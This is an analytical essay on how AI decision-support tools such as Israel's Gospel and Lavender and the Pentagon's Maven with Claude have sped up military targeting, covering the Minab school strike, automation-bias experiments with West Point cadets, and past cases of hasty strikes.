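Advocates reasonably answer the worry about haste by saying that time saved in analysis can go to the commander. If the force in the illustration doubled the approval time to 20 minutes, the whole process would still take 20.5 minutes, about a third of what it took before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the same point about ammunition, saying that staff could use the saved hours either to react sooner or to study the plan and its alternatives for longer.

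They present this as a possibility, but also warn of pressure in the other direction. Leaders who see how quickly a system moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still needs. Officers may also check less because they assume the system has already checked.

The available results suggest that forces have often used the time AI saves to reduce staff or strike more targets, rather than to review each target for longer. The XVIII Airborne Corps matched an earlier performance with a hundredth of the staff, and Maven contributed to more than 1,000 strikes in the first day of the Iran war. A force can divide its savings among all three uses, but more time for one leaves less for the others. Cukor's analyst, freed from gathering data, could spend a whole shift analyzing one target, or the same 18 minutes on each of 33 targets.

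Software can also make a review more thorough without lengthening it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches reports and other unstructured text for signs of civilians near a target. Staff can hardly do this by hand at the pace of the targeting cycle. However, the magazine saw a vendor's demonstration in June 2025, which is not evidence that such searches have changed any commander's decision.

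The Air Force's headline figures measure how long it takes to draft plans, not how long it takes to choose among them. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the DASH trials for its research laboratory, says that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. To test whether operators then use that attention to question the plan, the Air Force could plant a subtle error, such as Claude's unsuitable sensor, and record how long people look at the plan before they accept or reject it. For real operations, the Pentagon may already have the answer, because Maven carries requests to the people who approve them. Maven's records could show how long each proposal was open before approval, and whether that time has grown or shrunk since 2022.

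## What happened in Gaza and Iran when targets were produced faster?

Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli army has released such records. Most of what outsiders know about the time officers spend on each target comes from people who talked to journalists. Their accounts are most detailed for Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war with Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

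### People as the "bottleneck"

Two years before the war in Gaza, an Israeli intelligence commander argued for faster targeting in *The Human-Machine Team*. It was published in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom the Guardian later identified as Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200. He argued that an army cannot produce enough targets in wartime, however many people it assigns to the job, because people cannot process so much information. He called people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Votel's complaint about unread intelligence supports only the claim about finding targets. The claim about approval is harder to defend, because part of an officer's job is to reject bad targets, even though this slows the process.

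Israel already had a system called the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said that the forces had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the fighting of May 2021 the machine produced 100 in a day. Israel attacked about half of those. The army has said that the Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is for it to match the analyst's own identification completely. A close match could mean that the software is good, or that the analysts have stopped disagreeing with it.

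### Twenty seconds for a name

Lavender lists people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The length of the list depended on the minimum score the army set, and lowering that score adds people the software rated less likely to be militants.

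According to the officers, the army cleared Lavender's lists for general use about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. From then on nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks. That check would not reveal that a militant had passed his phone to another man, such as his brother.

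The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The army and the officers contradict each other about whether software identified militants. Their accounts of human review conflict less, because the army described what analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they did in practice. The officers had little to gain from saying they approved targets with almost no scrutiny, which makes them more believable, but outsiders cannot check their accounts or tell how many approvals were so brief.

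At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed 37,000 names in about three weeks of ten-hour days. A hundred officers working the same hours could have spent half an hour on each name and finished slightly sooner. If the army could not spare a hundred suitable officers, Sariel's bottleneck was a shortage of staff rather than a limit on how fast people can think.

The 90 per cent figure has also changed in the retelling. Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations that strikes in Gaza made with the Gospel and Lavender had an error rate of about 10 per cent. In Abraham's account, the figure applies to a sample of Lavender's names, not to strikes or to the Gospel. The error rate for strikes could differ, because officers may have caught some wrong names before a strike, and a strike on a correctly identified militant can still hit a house he has left.

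### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

American officials have been more open about their software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) adds that Maven suggested targets during the planning, supplied their precise coordinates, ranked them by importance, and used its AI tools to evaluate strikes afterwards.

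The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the system used weapon stocks and past performance to recommend munitions, and automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If so, software was used in the deliberative review itself. A lawyer who starts from a machine's draft may work faster and miss less, or may check only what the draft mentions. No public account shows how lawyers used these evaluations.

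Claude was only one part of Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude's job was to scan and summarise relevant documents quickly. CSIS says that language models let analysts question the system in ordinary English and can look for patterns among the thousands of objects that separate image-recognition models detect. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who led the Pentagon's early work on military AI, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Maven combines about 170 sources of information, and that it is fair to ask how much of this is AI and how much is ordinary data merging.

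The evidence does not support the claim that Claude chose the targets. Two people familiar with the planning told the Post that many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence, and the United States had been compiling its own list for decades. The public record does not show which targets Maven found and which it only sorted.

### A thousand targets in a day

The most quoted figure for the campaign is about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help, while Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven and Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000. The best-attested figure comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to Task & Purpose, he said that American forces used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours.

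Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data, report 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes a similar figure to Central Command, but for targets rather than strikes. The two counts are not interchangeable. The Post reports that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that the program has raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a single day.

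| Period | Reported American total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 targets | 1,000 |
| 96 hours | 2,000 targets | 500 |
| 28 February to 11 March | 5,500 targets | About 460 |
| 38 days | 13,000 strikes or targets | About 340 |
| Claimed capacity | 5,000 targets in a day | 5,000 |

The daily average fell after the first day, as expected of a force that started with a prepared list. At 5,000 a day, 38 days of strikes would have taken less than three, but the military would probably have run short of aircraft, missiles or worthwhile targets long before then.

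AI's contribution to the first day's pace is unclear. CSIS calls the pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Kane and Chaudhry say only that it was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If forces without Maven had reached anything near half the 2026 pace, the tenfold figure must measure something other than pace, such as output per staff member.

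### Where the 86 seconds come from

Critics often turn the first day's total into a review time. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets leave 86 seconds for each. Feldstein gave a rougher version, about seventy seconds. The sum is correct only if one person or team reviewed every target in turn, without a break, on the day of the strikes. Changing those assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

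| Who reviews 1,000 targets | In 24 hours | In three full days |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, without a break | 86 seconds | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| Twenty teams in parallel | 29 minutes | 86 minutes |

The table uses an invented number of teams because the Pentagon has not published the real one. Most of the review must have taken place before the war, because a force that opens with 1,000 strikes needs most of its targets ready. The Israeli army has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack.

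But the preparation may have been less careful than "thousands of hours" suggests. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's own inquiry said that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and that staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

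Parallel teams also don't speed up the final approval if one person has to give it. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, weapons planners and lawyers can divide a list among themselves, but approval usually rests with a three-star commander. If he personally approved 1,000 targets over three eight-hour days, he would have about 86 seconds for each. The popular figure is therefore plausible for the final approval but a poor estimate of the time spent on the whole review.

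Eighty-six seconds may be enough if the commander is confirming the work of people who checked the building the week before. Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations that a commander's conversations with his staff may be very brief except for highly sensitive targets, because he relies on them to explain why each target is on the list. For dynamic targets, he said, the process could take "single-digit minutes" from nomination to decision. Such a brief review depends on the earlier checks being sound, and in Minab those checks failed.

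### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Saturday and a school day, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in southern Iran learned that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes a father who collected his ten-year-old son and offered two small relatives a lift. They declined because their own father was on his way, and ten minutes later the boy's father heard the explosions.

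The missiles struck at least five buildings in the compound and collapsed the school. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it, though the Associated Press could not verify the number. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

The best count of the dead comes from Airwars, a London research group that identified 157 victims by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or under, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed in total and 95 to 111 were injured. Iranian state media gave death tolls as high as 175. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports a separate investigation by Drop Site News that found at least 156 dead, 120 of them children.

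### How a school stayed on the list

The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, some time between 2013 and 2016 the authorities fenced it off, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had been visible online for years.

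No one updated the American target records when the building changed. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and, for each one, an agency is responsible for keeping the entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry. Central Command based its coordinates on the old entry.

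At least one analyst had noticed the school by 2019. The New Indian Express reports that the analyst recorded the changes in a system not connected to the main targeting database. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), The New Arab's summary of CNN reporting, adds that a separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, and that those findings never reached the database either.

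CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, but senior commanders went ahead without doing so, according to a report carried by KEYT, a California broadcaster. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. It isn't clear whether the platform was Maven.

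The target then passed several groups of reviewers, all of whom seem to have trusted the old classification. Extra reviewers add little protection if they all assume the same record is right. If five reviewers each had an independent one-in-two chance of noticing the school, the chance that all five missed it would be about 3 per cent, but if they all relied on the same database entry, that chance could be close to 100 per cent.

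Civilian-harm specialists might have asked a different question, but Central Command had cut its team of them from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site, according to officials whose accounts The New Indian Express relayed. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped work on updating the no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date. His account is the strongest evidence linking the cuts to the strike, though it doesn't prove that a full team would have checked this building in time.

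### Old data, human error or AI?

In March the evidence suggested human error. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list, and he argued that AI would have been unlikely to make their mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Shanahan, who admitted he had few facts about the case, reached a similar view from experience. He thinks the school was a deliberate target in an existing database, and that newer images may not have looked very different from older ones. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

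Later reporting gave AI a larger role in the Iran school strike. Investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI all contributed, Bloomberg reports in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' summary. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. The company has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

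These accounts are consistent. People made the original error years before anybody used Claude in a war. Software then passed along their record without correcting it, although some staff believed it would. Albergotti may be right that a suitable tool would have found the school, but such a tool helps only if somebody has built it and uses it to search for contrary evidence. Whether people generally check less after a machine has worked on a target is a question for the experiments discussed later.

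A shortage of time did not cause the error either. The analyst noticed the school about seven years before the strike, and that observation would have stayed hidden in a slow campaign too because the databases were not connected. But haste seems to have removed the last good chance to catch the error. At ten minutes per target, twenty analysts could have compared old and recent images of 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours. Some changes would have taken longer to check, and Shanahan suspects that Central Command had too few targeting experts. But buildings, unlike mobile missile launchers, stay in place, so the commanders could have left any site with an unanswered alert off the first day's list.

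The US military may have feared that a delay would let Iranian forces disperse or fire first. That could justify an immediate strike on a missile site, but it is a weaker reason to attack a building whose current use nobody had checked. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which Article 57 requires. According to Hindustan Times, a UN-backed fact-finding mission went further in a non-binding report. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people.

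### An inquiry without a report

By 11 March a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible for the school strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the result of the investigation. In late June he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Central Command opened a formal investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the military delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

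In October officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report at least until after the November elections. The elections have passed, but the report is not known to have been released. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the department could delay this by describing the investigation as unfinished. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and published details in less than a month.

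The public does not know who approved the target, how long anybody looked at it, or whether Maven had ranked it or only stored it. One of the Post's sources said the target list described the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the area. Later accounts describe a Revolutionary Guard facility. It is also unclear whether the school was one of the hundreds of locations added to the list in the last weeks before the war.

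### Did the tempo work?

The military argument for speed is that an enemy who loses many launchers, radars and headquarters on the first day is less able to fire back. Two people familiar with the combined use of Maven and Claude told the Post that it reduced Iran's ability to counterattack and turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Shanahan says the United States decimated Iran's conventional forces at the very start. Hitting fixed sites at the same time also leaves the enemy no time to move what it can.

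Iran still fired back on a large scale. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an army report that calls the opening attack on American bases "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". American and allied forces intercepted most of it, but an undetected drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. Iran might have done much more damage if the United States had struck half as many targets, but there is no way to test this.

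Rapid targeting may have won the first days of the war, but it has not ended the fighting. Iran turned to cheap drones and to attacks on the Gulf states' oil and gas facilities, which faster strikes on its conventional forces could not prevent. Israel largely ended its strikes in April, but The Times of Israel's *Trump denies reported plan to sack ‘bad ass’ Hegseth as defense secretary* described the American war in December as "grinding" and "open-ended", while Trump insisted it was going well.

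Shanahan also questions the habit of boasting about a thousand targets a day. He says a force may need only ten if those ten bring down the regime. He has noticed that about two weeks into every American conflict, once forces have worked through the deliberate target list, commanders start asking for more. Software that can always supply more targets makes that request easier to meet, whether or not the extra targets matter.

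### What neither war can show about errors

A campaign's error rate is the share of attacked targets that were wrong. Feldstein said he did not know the rate for Iran, which may be classified or may never have been calculated. The known errors give only a minimum, because journalists investigate a missile that kills more than a hundred children but may never hear of one that destroys an empty warehouse. Two air forces attacked Iran, so it is harder to tell which was responsible for even the reported cases. At a Senate hearing, Cooper attributed at least a dozen incidents to a partner's munitions.

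Judging AI's effect also requires knowing how often people err without it. A tool that misidentified 10 per cent of suspects was an improvement if Israeli analysts working alone would have misidentified 15 per cent, but it made matters much worse if they would have misidentified 3 per cent. Abraham's account does not give the analysts' error rate. Shanahan says that people often assume human analysts make few mistakes and hold machines to a higher standard. He wants the Pentagon to compare how people and machines perform separately and together.

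For such a comparison to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent by the usual statistical standards, investigators would have to check about 2,300 randomly chosen targets in each group. The Iran campaign had enough targets for one group. McAuliffe recommends that people outside the unit that carried out a strike assess its results, and such people could also check these targets. A fair second group would be harder to find, because targets from earlier wars differ in other ways besides the software that helped to select them.

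## Can a person still judge a strike in the time that is left?

Shanahan proposed comparing how people and machines perform separately and together. Researchers have done this on a small scale and describe two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, as when an officer approves a strike on a lorry because the software has labelled it a launcher. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement, as when an officer ignores a correct warning that an apparent launcher is a lorry.

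Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, when a person acts on wrong advice, or of omission, when he does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The staff at Central Command who expected Maven to flag old intelligence may have made an error of omission over the school in Minab. Wood and colleagues mention two further risks of decision-support systems: the way software frames a choice can change what a person decides, and people often prefer doing something to doing nothing. Both matter when an officer works through a queue of proposed targets, because the software presents each one as something to strike and he has to find reasons not to.

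### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who did the same task in 2022.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After they answered, an adviser recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.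 Some rounds had no advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, estimated share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

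The last three rows use only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Elsewhere in the paper, Kahn and colleagues give lower figures for changed answers, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, and do not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

The result for automation bias is encouraging, but the result for algorithm aversion is doubtful. The AI advised cadets in 516 of the easier rounds and was correct in about half, or roughly 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of correct advice, almost nine in ten. Cadets who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right are very unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it.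 Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer. The measure is weak support for their conclusion that both groups were more prone to aversion than to bias.

### What training changed

The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 per cent). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). A commander would want his staff to take testing into account as the cadets did, provided that somebody has tested the software and told them the results.

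West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helped, though they do not claim to have proved it because nobody tested the same cadets before and after. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. But background in AI did not predict errors in that analysis, so lessons about AI may not explain the gap. West Point may attract or select people who are harder to sway. The three years between the surveys could also matter, because by 2025 far more people had seen a chatbot confidently state something false.

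The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of how 9,000 adults' backgrounds in AI affect their reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience in one index. People at the bottom of the index had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If they are right, an officer who has had one short course on AI may rely on it more than one who has had none.

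However, many participants had good reason to change their answers when advised, because they got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than chance. The study also included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both questions about AI completely correctly.

Many of the officers who will approve strikes are much older than cadets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, to find out which features mattered to them. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. But Lushenko measured attitudes, and an officer who values oversight in a survey may still approve a proposal with little scrutiny after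 reviewing dozens that night.

Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's general-audience account of his research, warns that too little trust is also a problem because it can prolong the approval of targets.

### What a shorter deadline does

Neither aircraft experiment isolates the effect of time, because the harder rounds combined a shorter time limit with more heavily obscured aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They rely on earlier research for the claim that time pressure makes automation bias more likely.

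In a classic experiment on time pressure, the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles and recorded which information they looked at (*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, 1988). With a limit of 25 seconds, people mostly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also changed their method, looking at fewer facts and tending to compare all the gambles on one feature instead of studying each gamble in turn.

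An officer reviewing targets can check just one thing about each, such as whether the name belongs to a man, as in the 20-second approvals an Israeli officer described. This is quick and catches one kind of mistake every time, but it misses all the others.

Payne and his colleagues also used a computer simulation to compare methods of choosing. When time was short, several simple rules gave better results than a thorough method that had to stop halfway. This is a good reason not to ask officers to do a full review in a tenth of the time. If they have only a minute, they may do better with two or three checks chosen in advance than with the first few pages of a long procedure, though a finished review would still be better.

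The evidence on overruling a machine is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency.

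### Ten rounds and a ten-hour shift

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers accepted wrong advice at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, they would approve about four of the 50. At the public's rate, they would approve about nine. Real targeting cells could approve many more, for several reasons.

Participants in the experiment answered before they saw any advice, so they had their own answer to compare it with. An officer in a targeting cell usually sees the proposal first. When the screen already labels an object as a launcher, he has to form his own view with that label in front of him.

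The experimental AI was also wrong about half the time, which is far worse than any tool an armed force would knowingly use. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A more accurate tool can still lead to fewer wrong targets, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If a tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers miss 10 per cent of the errors, they approve 10 wrong targets in every 1,000 proposals. If a better tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and reviewers miss 60 per cent of the errors, they approve six.

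Recognising aircraft is also simpler than most targeting. A feature such as a tapered wing is either present or absent, and in the easier rounds the screen showed everything needed for the answer. A decision to strike may depend on who lives in a building, which nobody can determine by comparing the building with a guide.

A real cell has some advantages over the cadets. Its members know that lives depend on their work, whereas the cadets earned 0.1 per cent of their course marks for finishing the survey. An officer can also ask a colleague or a lawyer. But he may be ten hours into a shift, while the median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes.

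Organisations can also cause errors that look like individual bias. Kahn and colleagues note that a procedure may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They think that early reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. If commanders set the standard too low, training reviewers to resist automation bias will not raise it.

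### The *Vincennes*, 1988

Past mistakes reveal conditions that laboratory tasks leave out. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

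Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. But according to the inquiry, Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. These crew members seem to have misread or misremembered correct data rather than distrusted it.

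Lack of time was an important cause, but not the only one. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. His ship was not in the gunfight, so he could give the aircraft more attention in the same few minutes. Checking its altitude takes seconds, but somebody has to do it before the crew becomes convinced it is under attack.

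### The Patriots, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed an American navy pilot in an F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and the units' habit of relying on the automated settings helped that error lead to a shooting.

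Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system. The investigators thought that the Tornado's flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it if the crew had waited.

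The deaths are often cited as a case of too much trust in a machine, but haste also contributed. A little more time might have saved the Tornado's crew even if the soldiers had kept trusting the software, because the software would have had time to correct itself. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the soldiers.

### Kabul, 2021

The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 was a different kind of failure. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and American forces expected another attack. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and interpreted its stops, and the containers its driver loaded, as preparations for a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

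Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch.

Eight hours of watching did not help much because most of what the analysts saw fitted both explanations. Either a bomber or an aid worker might visit an office and load containers. Observations that are equally likely under both explanations should leave the probability of each unchanged, however many there are. The analysts needed evidence that was more likely under one explanation than the other, such as who worked at the office the man visited. Yet each ambiguous stop seems to have made them more certain. They still made the final decision in a hurry,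 because they believed that a bomb might be on its way to the airport.

### When another minute helps

The value of more time therefore depends on whether the reviewer can reach the evidence that would change his mind. Suppose that a file contains an error, that a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find it, and that he is as likely to find it in one minute as in the next. These are the chances that he finds it before his time runs out:

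| Time for the review | Error visible in the file | No sign of the error in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6% | 0% |
| 86 seconds | 25% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | Over 99% | 0% |

The figures are invented, but the contrast explains why both sides can find cases that support their view. On the *Vincennes*, the correct altitude was available to anyone who looked, so a few calm seconds could have been enough. In Minab, the analyst's note about the school was in a separate system, so an officer could have reread the target file for half an hour without finding it. He needed both the time and a reason to look outside the file.

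Kabul proves that slow decisions can be bad, as advocates of speed can fairly say, but a quick decision would not necessarily have been better. A crew that fired after eight minutes would have had the same mistaken belief and even less chance to discover it.

### What an approval button proves

On 16 September 2026, the day Caine called for faster decisions, five witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission's notice for the hearing, mentions growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Oliverio reports that one witness, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button alone "does not demonstrate the control".

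Her point is hard to dispute. A click shows that somebody approved a strike, and perhaps who should answer for it, but not whether the person who clicked saw the evidence or had any real chance to refuse. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) makes the same distinction between being in the loop and being able to intervene, using the example of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell faster than anyone could step in.

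The witnesses came from research institutes, a university and human rights groups, and none represented the Pentagon, so their testimony cannot settle how American officers use the button. The Pentagon could answer, as Shanahan does, that a commander relies on his staff's earlier checks. It would then have to prove control with evidence from the whole review rather than from the final click.

### Can intuition replace deliberation?

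Some people make good decisions very quickly. Wood and Rebera argue that sound judgement often means seeing a situation correctly, an idea they take from Aristotle's account of virtue. People with good character, training and experience recognise what to do without working through a list of rules. They need to deliberate explicitly mainly when a case is unclear even to them. Wood and Rebera think such people can use an AI system responsibly without understanding how it works inside, as long as they know enough about what it does.

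They also think that trained people notice things that software misses. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant whom the law allows soldiers to attack, but miss a reason not to attack him. In their simplest example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an officer needs only a moment to see on the video that he has no weapon.

A naval case from 1991 supports them. Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, saw a radar contact heading for the American battleship USS *Missouri*. American attack aircraft had been returning along a similar path at a similar speed. Riley felt that this contact was a missile, and within about a minute and a half he ordered the ship to fire. He was right, but he could not fully explain how he knew. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied the case, suggested that the missile's low altitude had made it appear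 on the radar later than an aircraft would have. But people remember Riley because he was right. If the contact had been an American aircraft, his certainty would have sounded much like the *Vincennes* crew's.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman agreed on when to trust intuition, although Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked and Kahneman people whose intuition failed. The situation must contain regular cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A person's confidence in his intuition is not a reliable guide to whether it is right.

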